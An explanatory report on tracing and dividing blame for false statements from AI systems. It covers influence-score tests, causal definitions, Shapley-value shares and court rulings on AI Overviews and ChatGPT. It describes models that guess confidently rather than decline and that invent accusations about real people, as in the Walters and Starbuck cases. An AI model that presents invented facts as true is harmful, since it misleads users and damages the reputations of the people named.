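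Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested influence scores as a way to find which fine-tuning examples taught four open models to say that they could not answer a question. They ranked the examples, selected 2.5% of them, and either deleted them, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses. Deletion and doubling had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses changed how often the models declined to answer, in the intended direction, and had much more effect than rewriting random examples.

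Influence scores can show a developer which examples are worth rewriting to repair a model, but they are less useful for assigning blame. A rewritten example teaches the model something new, so a strong effect shows that the example was a good place to intervene, not that the original caused the error. Deleting the example is closer to a but-for test, a test of whether the error would have occurred without it, and the scores did poorly on deletion.

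### False statements that no document contains

The one-weight model in the earlier example predicted a deadline of 36 days, although every document it learned from gave 30 or 60. Language models can also produce statements that appear nowhere in their training text, though they do more than average numbers.

A model learns which answers are common and which words tend to occur together, and it uses these patterns to fill gaps. In a study by Christoph and colleagues, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, models gave correct facts even though no training sentence named both of the entities involved. Christoph and colleagues attributed this to a preference for common answers and to knowledge of related facts. The same process produces falsehoods when the common answer is wrong. A model that has read hundreds of home insurance policies, most of which cover burst pipes, may wrongly say that a policy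 it has never seen covers them too, even if every policy it read was accurate for the insurer that wrote it.

The model could decline to answer instead, but developers often train and test models in ways that discourage this. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly would earn 20 points on average over 100 such questions by guessing and none by declining. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would earn 20 − 80 = −60 points, and declining would be better. Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm, argued that tests without a penalty for wrong answers encourage models and the companies that train them to attempt every question. A developer that used scores from such a test as a reward in training would teach the model to guess.

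Fine-tuning examples can teach the same habit. Luo and colleagues used their scores to identify examples that discourage a model from declining to answer. In one, the question was whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them anyway. A developer, or a deployer that does its own fine-tuning, could include many such examples without any false documents.

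Leading models differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a test of factual recall that deducts points for wrong answers. Its "hallucination rate" is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partial answers and refusals). In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

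These rates are shares of the questions a model did not answer correctly, not of all its responses. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, so a rate of 11% on the remainder means that about 5% of all its responses were false. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it was right about 65% of the time and wrong about 17% of the time. It answered more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but made more than three times as many false statements. The rates don't carry over directly to an assistant that searches documents, but they give some idea of what a model may do when the search finds nothing.

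The differences reflect developers' decisions more than gaps in the training data. OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded only a modest rise in accuracy. The deployer may also have some control. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at the high reasoning setting, but Artificial Analysis lists it at 4% at the medium setting. An insurer can look up these figures before choosing a model and its settings.

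### What a case against a data supplier would require

To blame a supplier for a false statement, the developer would have to show that the supplier's text contained the claim, that the model trained on that text, and that the model would not have made the statement otherwise. A text search and the developer's purchase records can establish the first two, but the third is much harder to show. Text that doesn't make the claim, such as a dateline from Buenos Aires, may get a high influence score. Even if the supplier's text did make the claim, the model might have learned it from other websites. A low score doesn't rule out the supplier either, because the influence can be spread over many copies of the claim.

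Retraining the model without the supplier's whole collection would be a better test than scoring its articles one by one, and would take a handful of training runs instead of millions. Following Dai and colleagues, the developer should repeat the comparison from several random starting points and also retrain without an equal amount of similar text from another source, since losing any large body of text can change a model. For a commercial model trained on much of the web, even one extra run would cost far more than the damage from a burst pipe.

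The test is more realistic for fine-tuning, where the datasets are small. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion weights on collections in which half the examples were deliberately bad, such as harmful medical advice. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the bad behaviour in every case. But half the data was bad, and the behaviour was a general tendency rather than a single false fact. They also caution that scores calculated for one statement tend to favour text with similar wording. The test could be credible against the supplier of a specialised dataset on insurance claims, but probably not against the supplier of a few articles among billions.

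Access limits who can run any of these tests.

| Method | What it needs | Who normally has it |
|---|---|---|
| Text search or exact matching | The training text | Developer; a supplier for its own text; anyone if the text is public |
| GradSim, TrackStar or K-FAC | The training text, the model's weights and the computing power to process the text again | Developer |
| Trajectory-based methods | The same, plus a record of the training run, including the order of the examples and the size of each step | Developer, if it kept the record |
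| Retraining without a supplier's text | The training text, the original settings and the computing power to train again | Developer |

Tracing a statement to training data takes a lot of computing time, even without retraining. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples with a standard influence function. At that rate, five million examples would take about 67 days, though more processors would shorten this. A simpler method, which compares each example with a direction inside the model that represents a trait such as flattery, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples. It is better suited to investigating a general tendency than a single false answer.

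An insurer that buys a closed model can therefore run none of these tests on the developer's training data, though it could examine any data it used for its own fine-tuning. The developer can run them all, but it benefits if the result points to a supplier, and it chooses the method, the sample of text and the wording of the query. Anyone relying on its findings should ask for those choices in writing and for the scores of comparable text from other sources. The supplier has only its own files, so it can show that they don't contain the false claim but not that they had no influence on the model.

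## Dividing the cause among parts that acted together

When the insurer repaired one part at a time, it was running but-for tests. These tests show whether an error depends on a part, but they can't divide the error among several parts and sometimes miss a cause.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the prompt contains both the 2023 policy and an old leaflet that also promises cover, and either alone would produce the false answer. Removing just one would not change the answer, so by the but-for test neither document caused it, even though the answer came from them.

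The test has the opposite problem with faults that do harm only together. Suppose the index holds the 2023 policy and the search vendor's retriever has no filter for superseded documents. Either adding the filter or removing the old policy from the index would have kept that policy from reaching the model. Each fault is therefore a but-for cause of the entire error, so the insurer and the vendor can each correctly blame the other.

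One cause can also pre-empt another by producing the result first. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Similarly, the model may have learned in training that home policies cover burst pipes, and would give that answer without any documents. In the actual run, it copied the promise from the 2023 page. The answer would have been false without the page, so the page fails the but-for test even though the answer came from it.

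### Halpern and Pearl's definition of actual cause

The computer scientists Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define cause in a way that handles all three cases. They describe a situation with variables, such as whether the page was in the prompt, and equations that show how each variable depends on the others. An event is then an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

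- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some hypothetical change to the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event. Without the event, the outcome disappears. With the event, the outcome still occurs, even if only part of the hypothetical change applies and some of the remaining variables keep their actual values.
- The event contains nothing unnecessary. If lighting a match caused a fire, "lighting a match and sneezing" doesn't count as the cause.

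In the case of the policy and the leaflet, the hypothetical change is to remove the leaflet. The answer is then false with the policy and correct without it, so the policy is a cause. Removing the policy instead shows that the leaflet is also a cause. When two faults do harm only together, the test doesn't need this change, because correcting either fault alone would prevent the harm.

Pre-emption requires two more variables, one for whether the model copied the page and one for whether it answered from memory. In the actual run, it copied the page and did not answer from memory. The page is a cause because the false answer disappears when the investigator removes the page and holds "answered from memory" at its actual value, "no". What the model learned in training fails the second condition, so it is not a cause. The investigator would have to remove the page to make the answer depend on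 that training, but if "answered from memory" then stays at "no", the model doesn't give the false answer.

Without those two variables, the page and the training would look like two equally good causes. Halpern and Pearl accept that the result depends on how someone models the situation, and think the argument should therefore be about which model describes the world better. In the insurer's case, changing a figure on the page and asking again can settle part of that argument by showing whether the language model was copying.

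*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplifies the second condition. The investigator may now hold other variables only at the values they actually had. The page still counts as a cause in the pre-emption case, but the policy and the leaflet are a cause only as a pair, and each alone is "part of a cause". This version is more useful in an investigator's report because it distinguishes cases where either document was enough to produce the false statement from cases where both faults were needed.

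Lawyers have a similar test, called NESS, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed in detail. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the result. The leaflet passes, since it was sufficient on its own. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, objects that the test doesn't define "sufficient". In one example, Pamela drinks poisoned tea, but someone shoots her dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it still look sufficient for death, so the poisoning seems to count as a cause of her death, even though the bullet killed her.

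### Degrees of responsibility and blame

All these definitions give a yes-or-no answer. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* adds a degree of responsibility for each cause, equal to 1 ÷ (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause.

Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one vote could decide the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1 ÷ (5 + 1) = 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each has a degree of 1. Likewise, the policy and the leaflet would each have a degree of 1/2, and if ten pages made the same promise, each would have a degree of 1/10. If two faults did harm only together, each would have a degree of 1.

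The degrees can't be used as shares to divide a bill, because they add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and to 6 in the 6–5 election. The formula is also somewhat arbitrary. Halpern calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that 1 ÷ 2ᵏ might sometimes fit people's intuitions better. Each voter in the 11–0 election would then have a degree of 1/32.

Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected, given what they believed before they acted. For example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and each knows that only one of the ten rifles holds a live bullet, but not which one. The marksman with the bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0. Before firing, each believed there was a one-in-ten chance that he had the bullet, so each has a degree of blame of (1/10 × 1) + (9/10 × 0) = 1/10.

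The result depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. In another of their examples, a doctor doesn't know that a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure, and a patient dies. The doctor's blame is 0 if calculated from what the doctor believed, but high if calculated from what the medical literature would have shown. An insurer that never considered that its index might contain an old policy would also have no blame by its own beliefs. But a few tests would almost certainly have revealed such a frequent error, so if the insurer should have run them, it should have known about the error.

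### Shapley values for the insurer's assistant

Dividing the whole error requires numbers that add up to it. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, has this property. To calculate it, the insurer needs the false-answer rate for every combination of faulty and repaired parts. Suppose 200 runs of each combination give these rates:

| Parts in their faulty state | False-answer rate |
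|---|---|
| None | 0.02 |
| Old policy (D) | 0.10 |
| Retriever (R) | 0.04 |
| Model (M) | 0.06 |
| D and R | 0.50 |
| D and M | 0.30 |
| R and M | 0.10 |
| D, R and M | 0.90 |

Even with all three parts repaired, 2% of answers are false, so the three faults together add 88 percentage points to the error rate. We can divide this increase among them by starting from the repaired system and adding the faults one at a time. Each fault's contribution is the rise in the error rate when it is added, which depends on which faults are already present. Its Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order.

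| Order in which the faults arrive | Added by D | Added by R | Added by M |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, R, M | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D, M, R | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| R, D, M | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| R, M, D | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| M, D, R | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.04 |
| M, R, D | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

The averages add up to 0.88, so the old policy accounts for about 47% of the increase, the retriever for 32% and the model for 22% (these sum to 101% because of rounding). With 200 runs of each combination, the 95% margin of error on each average is about 0.03.

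In general, for n parts, the share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of faulty parts other than part i, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the error rate when only those parts are faulty. The sum covers every S, including the empty set. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S arrive before part i.

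The number of combinations doubles with each added part. Three parts have eight combinations, but ten have 1,024, which would require 204,800 runs at 200 per combination. *Causal Agent Replay*, which applies the method to the steps of an AI agent's run, therefore samples random orderings of the steps. In a simulated failure that required two steps to go wrong together, the method assigned those steps 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91, and assigned an irrelevant third step about zero.

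### Why one-at-a-time figures mislead

The drops from repairing one fault at a time (0.80, 0.60 and 0.40) overlap, so they add up to 1.80, about twice the total increase of 0.88. Introducing one fault at a time leaves most of that increase unexplained, because the old policy adds 0.08, the retriever 0.02 and the model 0.04, for a total of 0.14.

Repairs can undercount as well as overcount. If the policy and the leaflet are each enough to produce the false answer, removing either one alone prevents nothing, and the drops add up to zero. *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) describes both problems in teams of decision-makers. Blaming each member for what it alone could have improved can assign more blame than the total loss, or very little when several members would have had to change together.

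Rescaling the figures to add up to 100% hides the problem without solving it. *SETA* (2026), a method for finding faults in systems made of several AI components, turns its scores into "attribution weights" by dividing each one by their sum. Its scores come from how components' deviations relate to system failures, not from repairs, but the insurer's figures could be rescaled in the same way. The repairs would then give the old policy 44%, the retriever 33% and the model 22%. Introducing the faults one at a time would give 57%, 14% and 29%. The retriever gets a larger share than the model in the first calculation and a smaller share in the second, so a search vendor would prefer the second and a model developer the first.

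### Who counts as one party

The Shapley value also depends on how the investigator groups the parts. The insurer runs both the index and the retriever, so it could reasonably ask to count as one party. There are then only two orders. The model adds 0.04 if it arrives first and 0.40 if it arrives second, an average of 0.22. Grouping the parts this way raises the model's share from 0.19 to 0.22 and lowers the insurer's from 0.69 to 0.66, although nothing in the system has changed. If the companies divided a $10,000 loss in proportion to these shares, the developer would pay $2,500 instead of about $2,160.

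The difference comes from errors that need all three faults. Acting alone, the faults add a total of 0.14, and pairs of faults add a further 0.56 beyond those individual effects. The remaining 0.18 appears only when all three are present. The Shapley value divides this 0.18 equally among the parties, so the model gets 0.06 of it with three parties and 0.09 with two.

Chockler and Halpern's measure has a similar weakness. In an example from Halpern's 2014 paper, one voter controls eight votes, another controls three, and both back the winner. If each must cast all their votes for the same candidate, only the larger voter caused the victory. If they can split their votes, the smaller voter is also a cause, with a degree of responsibility of 1/2. The degree would still be 1/2 if the smaller voter had one vote and the larger had a thousand.

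Treating the index and the retriever separately makes sense when deciding what to repair, since the insurer can change either without the other. When dividing money between two companies, counting each company as one party seems more natural, but then a company could reduce its share by taking over a supplier's part of the system. The contract should therefore specify how the parts are grouped before anyone knows the rates.

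### What the faulty parts are compared with

Every rate in the table except the last depends on a replacement that someone chose. If a stronger replacement model lowered the rate to 0.20 instead of 0.50, and the other rates stayed the same, the original model's Shapley value would rise from 0.19 to 0.29. Calling the original model "faulty" means the developer should have supplied something more like the replacement. Deciding what counts as a "correct index" involves a similar judgement. It could omit the 2023 policy, or keep it for old claims and mark it as superseded, and the two versions might produce different error rates.

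*Causal Agent Replay* uses the same agent on another attempt as its baseline, so it measures whether the agent was unlucky, not whether it was worse than it should have been. If a model ignored the date every time, replaying that step would show no effect. This baseline suits an engineer looking for where a run went wrong, but under it a supplier whose product fails consistently would escape blame.

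Halpern's discussion of pollution shows that whether one party's act is a cause can depend on what another party could have done. One factory discharges 15 units of effluent and another discharges 13, and 14 units are enough to cause injury. The first factory's discharge is a cause, since the second's 13 units would not have been enough alone. If the first factory could discharge only 15 units or none, the second's discharge was not a cause. But if the first could have discharged four units, the second's 13 would then have made the difference, so its discharge is a cause by Halpern and Pearl's original definition. Halpern thinks the choice between these two analyses should depend on the options the first factory really had. That reasoning supports limiting the insurer's replacements to components available at the time.

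Many of these baselines come from the law. Halpern gives the example of a seat belt that breaks in a fatal crash. If the belt fell short of the legal standard, people could call it a cause of the death. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, they would blame the circumstances of the crash.

An engineering definition of cause can also depend on who had a duty to do what. Under the rule in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, a checking agent is at fault for missing an invented fact when checking was explicitly its job. To apply that rule, an investigator first has to know who was supposed to check, and between two companies that depends on their contract.

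### Whether a causal share is a fair share of blame

The best argument for using Shapley values is that only they satisfy all three conditions that Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) propose in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* for dividing a group's blame among its members. The shares should add up to the total, renaming the members should make no difference, and a member that contributes more to every possible group should not receive a smaller share. With Shapley values, neither side gains an advantage by choosing which repair to try first. Friedenberg and Halpern cite Ferey and Dehez, who applied the method to injuries in which each wrongdoer's act affected how much damage the next one did, and found that the results seemed to fit some earlier court decisions.

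The method has weaknesses even as a measure of cause. Only 0.14 of the 0.88 increase comes from faults acting singly. The other 0.74 comes from combinations. Dividing it equally is a convention, since no further test would show which part of a combination was responsible. The philosopher David Cooper raised a similar objection to dividing collective responsibility, comparing it to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine. Anyone who accepts his argument would reject the requirement that individual shares add up to the total.

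Triantafyllou and colleagues show that Shapley values can also assign a member of a team more blame after it changes its behaviour in a way that helps the team. Suppose the insurer's search vendor adjusts the retriever and the assistant's false-answer rate falls from 0.90 to 0.85, but the new settings would raise the rate with the replacement model from 0.50 to 0.80. If the other rates stay the same, the retriever's share of the blame rises from 0.28 to 0.31. A vendor that paid according to its share would have a reason not to make the adjustment. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a method that avoids this problem but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

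A more basic objection is that blame depends on things the error rates don't measure. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes Shapley values as a tool for "fair responsibility allocation". But Chockler and Halpern say that even their own measure of blame leaves out a person's intentions and alternatives, both of which moral judgement needs. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that each party's responsibility for an AI system's output should depend on how specific its intentions were and what it could foresee. He notes that courts have always divided fault by a rule instead of treating each share as a precise probability.

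The cost of preventing the error also matters, and Friedenberg and Halpern include it before they divide the blame. In their example, a committee of seven rejects a bill that everyone wanted to pass. Two members cast the same vote and held the same beliefs about the others, but changing her vote would have cost one of them 2,000 units and the other 500. The first has a degree of blame of 0.073 and the second 0.120. The insurer could have deleted the 2023 page in minutes, while making a model reliably notice dates may take a developer months. Including those costs would probably give the insurer more than the 0.69 it gets from error rates alone.

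Shapley values are therefore a reasonable starting point for companies that were about equally careless and have agreed on the baseline and the grouping. They are a poor substitute for asking what each company knew. Suppose one insurer received a complaint about the burst-pipe answer in January and left the old policy in its index, while another with an identical system had no warning. Both would have the same eight error rates and the same share of 0.41 for the old policy, but the first insurer would deserve more blame.

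## What courts have asked when an AI statement harms someone

A court would probably take more interest in the January complaint than in either insurer's error rates. No court in the table's six cases has determined which component failed. Judges have asked whose statement it was, what the company knew, whether anyone believed it, and what harm it caused the person who sued.

| Case | Stage | Result | Did the court ask which component failed? |
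|---|---|---|---|
| Two publishers v. Google, Munich, May 2026 | Interim injunction | Mostly for the publishers | No, but it compared the AI summary with the linked pages |
| Perfume distributor v. Google, Berlin, June 2026 | Interim injunction | For Google | No |
| Walters v. OpenAI, Georgia, May 2025 | Summary judgment | For OpenAI | No |
| Starbuck v. Google, Delaware, July 2026 | Motion to dismiss | The case continues | No |
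| Wolf River Electric v. Google, Minnesota, January 2026 | Dispute over which court should hear the case | For Wolf River | The court did not reach the merits |
| Moffatt v. Air Canada, British Columbia, February 2024 | Final decision of a small-claims tribunal | For the customer | No |

### Munich: a summary that its sources did not support

Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", German for "scam", to searches for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop. On 20 January 2026, the AI Overview for the suggested search began with "Yes" and said the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed features of the supposed scam, such as luring customers into paid subscriptions without their knowledge, and gave advice on what to do. A similar version appeared six days later. Both linked the publisher to companies it had nothing to do with and cited a law firm's warning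 that didn't mention the publisher.

The publisher and one of its subsidiaries emailed Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still produced much the same overview. On 24 February, Google asked for more information.

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the requested interim injunction (LG München I, case 26 O 869/26). It banned eight of the ten statements the publisher had listed, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

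German law lets a court order anyone who has caused an unlawful interference to stop, without proof of fault. But the Federal Court of Justice has held that search engines need to act only once they learn of an obvious violation, because they can't check everything they link to. Google argued that this rule also covered AI Overviews, so the court hearing the case had to decide whether the overview presented other people's statements or was a statement by Google.

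The court held that Google had made the statement itself (paragraphs 34 to 36). The overview answered the question in its own words and under its own headings, and only Google had influence over the AI and its algorithms. Above all, the overview contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. No page connected the publishers with the other companies or described frequent name changes. The court added that an ordinary list of search results would hardly have included the law firm's article, let alone put it first.

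An investigator would make the same check for support, but to find out what failed. Missing support suggests a fault in the model, or a passage that never reached it. The court instead took it to mean that nobody but Google could have made the statement. The court had no reason to separate the search, the model and the page on which the overview appears, because Google runs all three.

The publishers could also make this check without Google's logs, using only the linked pages and a record of what the screen had shown. Google declined to confirm that the overviews had appeared, but the court accepted emails with the overviews attached and a printout of a results page.

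In paragraph 39, the court said Google could have made the same comparison itself. Google can't investigate every website, but it can compare its own summary with the source pages, automatically if necessary. The court left open in paragraph 45 whether Google must do so before anyone complains. Here the publishers had complained, and Google still had not made the comparison. The court also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations, since Google can compare the texts without contacting whoever wrote the pages.

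*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty may matter more to search companies than the ruling on whose statement it was. After a complaint, one person can read the few linked pages in minutes, but checking every overview in advance is much harder. The automatic checkers described earlier miss many natural errors and raise many false alarms, so a general duty to check would either leave falsehoods in place or suppress a lot of accurate text.

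Google also argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered in paragraph 43 that readers' ability to disprove a statement doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. German courts already apply this rule to front-page headlines that make sense without the article inside. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone treated overviews as unreliable and opened every link.

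According to paragraph 46, if Google had to act only on violations that were obvious at first sight, people harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have nobody to sue. The publishers couldn't sue the owners of the linked pages, because those pages didn't contain the statements.

The rest of the judgment is less favourable to claimants than these paragraphs suggest. Google had to show that statements were true if they seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, and a few reviews by unknown customers weren't enough. But the court didn't think that working with a debt collector was damaging in that way, so the publishers had to disprove that claim themselves, and they failed. The court also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but the overview never stated.

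The court gave little weight to Google's free-speech argument. It treated some of the banned statements as opinions, which German law protects strongly, but observed that an algorithm had produced them and that they expressed no person's conviction. They also rested on false facts.

By the time of the judgment, Google's overviews had changed, and one warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. The court still saw a risk of repetition because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and couldn't rule out that its system would produce the old statements again. Engineers would likewise not treat a few clean reruns as proof that an error is gone.

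Google could not rely on the EU's Digital Services Act either. Under the Act, companies that store other people's content are not liable for it until they know it is illegal, but the court had already found that this content was Google's own.

The injunction orders Google to stop but awards no damages. Under the German Civil Code, a claim for damages of this kind requires intent or negligence. To win one, the publishers would have to show what Google did wrong, and the cause of the error could matter much more. Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

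### Berlin: a new format for search results

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, ruled for the operator of a search engine with the same kind of AI summaries (case 52 O 62/26 eV). The names are blacked out in the published text, but *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a comparison of the two rulings by the law firm SKW Schwarz, identifies the product as Google's AI Overview.

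The applicant sold branded perfumes. When users asked for "Duftzwillinge" (scent twins), the AI summaries listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The applicant sought an interim injunction under trademark and unfair-competition law, and the court refused.

A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and controls that use, and the court found that Google did neither. It held that a reasonably attentive user understands that Google has merely created a new format for search results and doesn't expect Google to write its own content, and that this would be true even if the summary didn't refer to its sources (paragraph 42). Google also didn't control the content, which depended entirely on what information published by others matched the question (paragraph 43). The unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume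 seller don't compete, and Google earned nothing from the links in the summaries.

SKW Schwarz argues that the two judgments don't necessarily contradict each other. The Berlin summaries largely matched the search results below them, whereas the Munich overviews added accusations and advice. The legal questions also differed, since a company can make a false statement about a perfume seller without using the seller's trademark to sell anything. The Berlin applicant had not based its case on an invented fact and expressly left aside whether Google had failed to act after a warning.

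The results are therefore compatible, but some of the courts' reasoning conflicts. One court held that only Google has influence over the algorithms, while the other held that Google has no decisive influence over the content. One thought users read the overview as an answer, while the other thought they read it as a digest of links.

The technical evidence on control supports the Munich court more than the Berlin court. Xu and colleagues found unsupported claims in AI Overviews, and those claims can't have depended only on what the cited pages contain. The Berlin court's description fits an overview that follows its sources, and most individual claims do follow them.

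Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach. It warns that treating every generated answer as the company's own could greatly widen liability and encourage companies to suppress too much. It also notes that the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content doesn't treat developers as having authored everything their models write. This is weak support because transparency rules don't determine who is liable for a false accusation. The worry about suppression is more serious, although the Munich court noted that Google had offered no evidence that liability would make AI search impossible.

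### Walters v. OpenAI: a reader who did not believe it

Under American defamation law, the person who sues must generally show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement to somebody else, was at fault in doing so, and caused harm. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI and lost on several of these points.

In 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a website about guns, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. The summary was accurate when he pasted in parts of the complaint. But when he gave ChatGPT a link, it first replied that it couldn't open the link, and after he tried again it produced a summary in which Walters was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The real complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the summary was false, and he never published it.

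The Superior Court of Gwinnett County, Georgia, granted summary judgment to OpenAI in May 2025. Summary judgment ends a case before trial when the evidence both sides have exchanged leaves nothing for a jury to decide.

The court first held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the link, and OpenAI warned users that its answers could be wrong. Riehl himself did not believe the accusation.

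Walters also failed to prove fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and the court declined to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes errors as negligent in itself. Because the court regarded him as a public figure, he also had to prove "actual malice", which means knowing a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. According to the later Delaware decision in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Walters relied on the fact that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could invent things. But he had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

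Finally, Walters had suffered no loss. The only reader had rejected the story, and Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The record contained an unusually clear technical explanation of the error. The model had no document to summarise and should have declined, so it had invented its answer rather than distorted a source. The court used those facts to decide what Riehl could reasonably believe, not to identify the faulty component. If Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent in letting the model answer after it failed to open the link, the court would have had a specific failure to assess, instead of the general fact that language models make mistakes.

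The decision does not establish a general rule that warnings protect developers. Riehl had an accurate summary of part of the same lawsuit, a message that the link wouldn't open, and a professional habit of checking, all of which a customer asking an insurer about her own policy lacks.

### Starbuck v. Google: what notice can prove

Robby Starbuck, an American activist and filmmaker, sued Google in October 2025 over 22 statements its AI tools made between 14 August and 17 October of that year. They included false reports of sexual assault, a criminal record and participation in the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them is true. On 24 July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case.

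A motion to dismiss comes before the parties exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they could support a claim. Delaware's standard is particularly low, requiring only that success be possible rather than probable. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that Google did anything Starbuck alleges.

Unlike Walters, Starbuck had a history of complaints to Google. In December 2023, he posted on X that Google's Bard chatbot was linking him to a white supremacist, and tagged Google's chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, but in February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck posted again that month. In his lawsuit, he also relies on two letters that Google's legal department received on 31 July and 12 August 2025, just before the first of the 22 statements.

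Starbuck is a public figure for the purposes of the motion, so he too must prove actual malice. When the defendant is an organisation, American law requires the claimant to prove that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind, not just that somebody in the company knew the statement was false. At a newspaper, those people would be the reporter and the editor who approved the story, but nobody at Google approved any of these answers before they appeared.

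Google argued that letters to its lawyers proved nothing about the engineers responsible for its AI. Adams replied that there was little case law on applying the rule to an AI system, and that teams build these systems, so the responsible people might include the legal department. The court had not seen the letters, but it was also possible that they listed the same false statements and reached the people who police the AI's answers, and that those people could have acted but did not. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual balance of probabilities.

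At that point, which component was at fault could matter. If the false statements came from a web page that the system kept retrieving, Google could probably have blocked the page within days of receiving a letter. If the model learned them in training or made them up anew each time, a reliable fix would be harder, although Google might have filtered answers that mentioned Starbuck. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but the judge found no authority that required this at such an early stage.

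A similar issue arose over the earlier complaints, which concerned Bard. Google combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024, and Starbuck argues that Google's refusal to correct Bard is evidence of malice regarding Gemini. The judge allowed the argument because the two might share a design. An investigator would want to know which model version produced each statement. If Google had replaced the model, the earlier complaints would still show that it knew its chatbots invented things about Starbuck, but not that it knew of the later statements.

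The complaint also cites the chatbot's own output as evidence against Google. Starbuck alleges that this output included admissions that the AI had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whom Google executives dislike politically. Google objected that Starbuck calls the AI a habitual source of falsehoods but asks the court to believe it on these two points. The judge replied that rejecting the admissions now would mean assuming that the AI's output was never true, and that the AI could have tracked its users and had information about its own design. She called the theory of deliberate engineering "sensational", as does *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026), but left it for the parties to test with evidence.

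That evidence will probably undermine both admissions. A language model doesn't count the people it has answered, so it had no access to the figure unless Google had connected it to usage records. It can generate an exact seven-digit number as easily as a round one. A model also has no access to its developer's motives. The experiments on self-explanation described earlier give no reason to trust a model's account of why its developer built it as it did, especially if the user's questions suggested the answer. Google's server logs and internal messages would be far better evidence on both points.

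The judge also mentioned Starbuck's allegation that the AI invented its sources, because courts have treated fabrication as a sign of actual malice. That inference works for a journalist, who knows when a source is imaginary, but not for a language model, which can invent one without anyone at the company knowing. Invented sources would be evidence about Google's state of mind only if Google had learned of them and failed to act.

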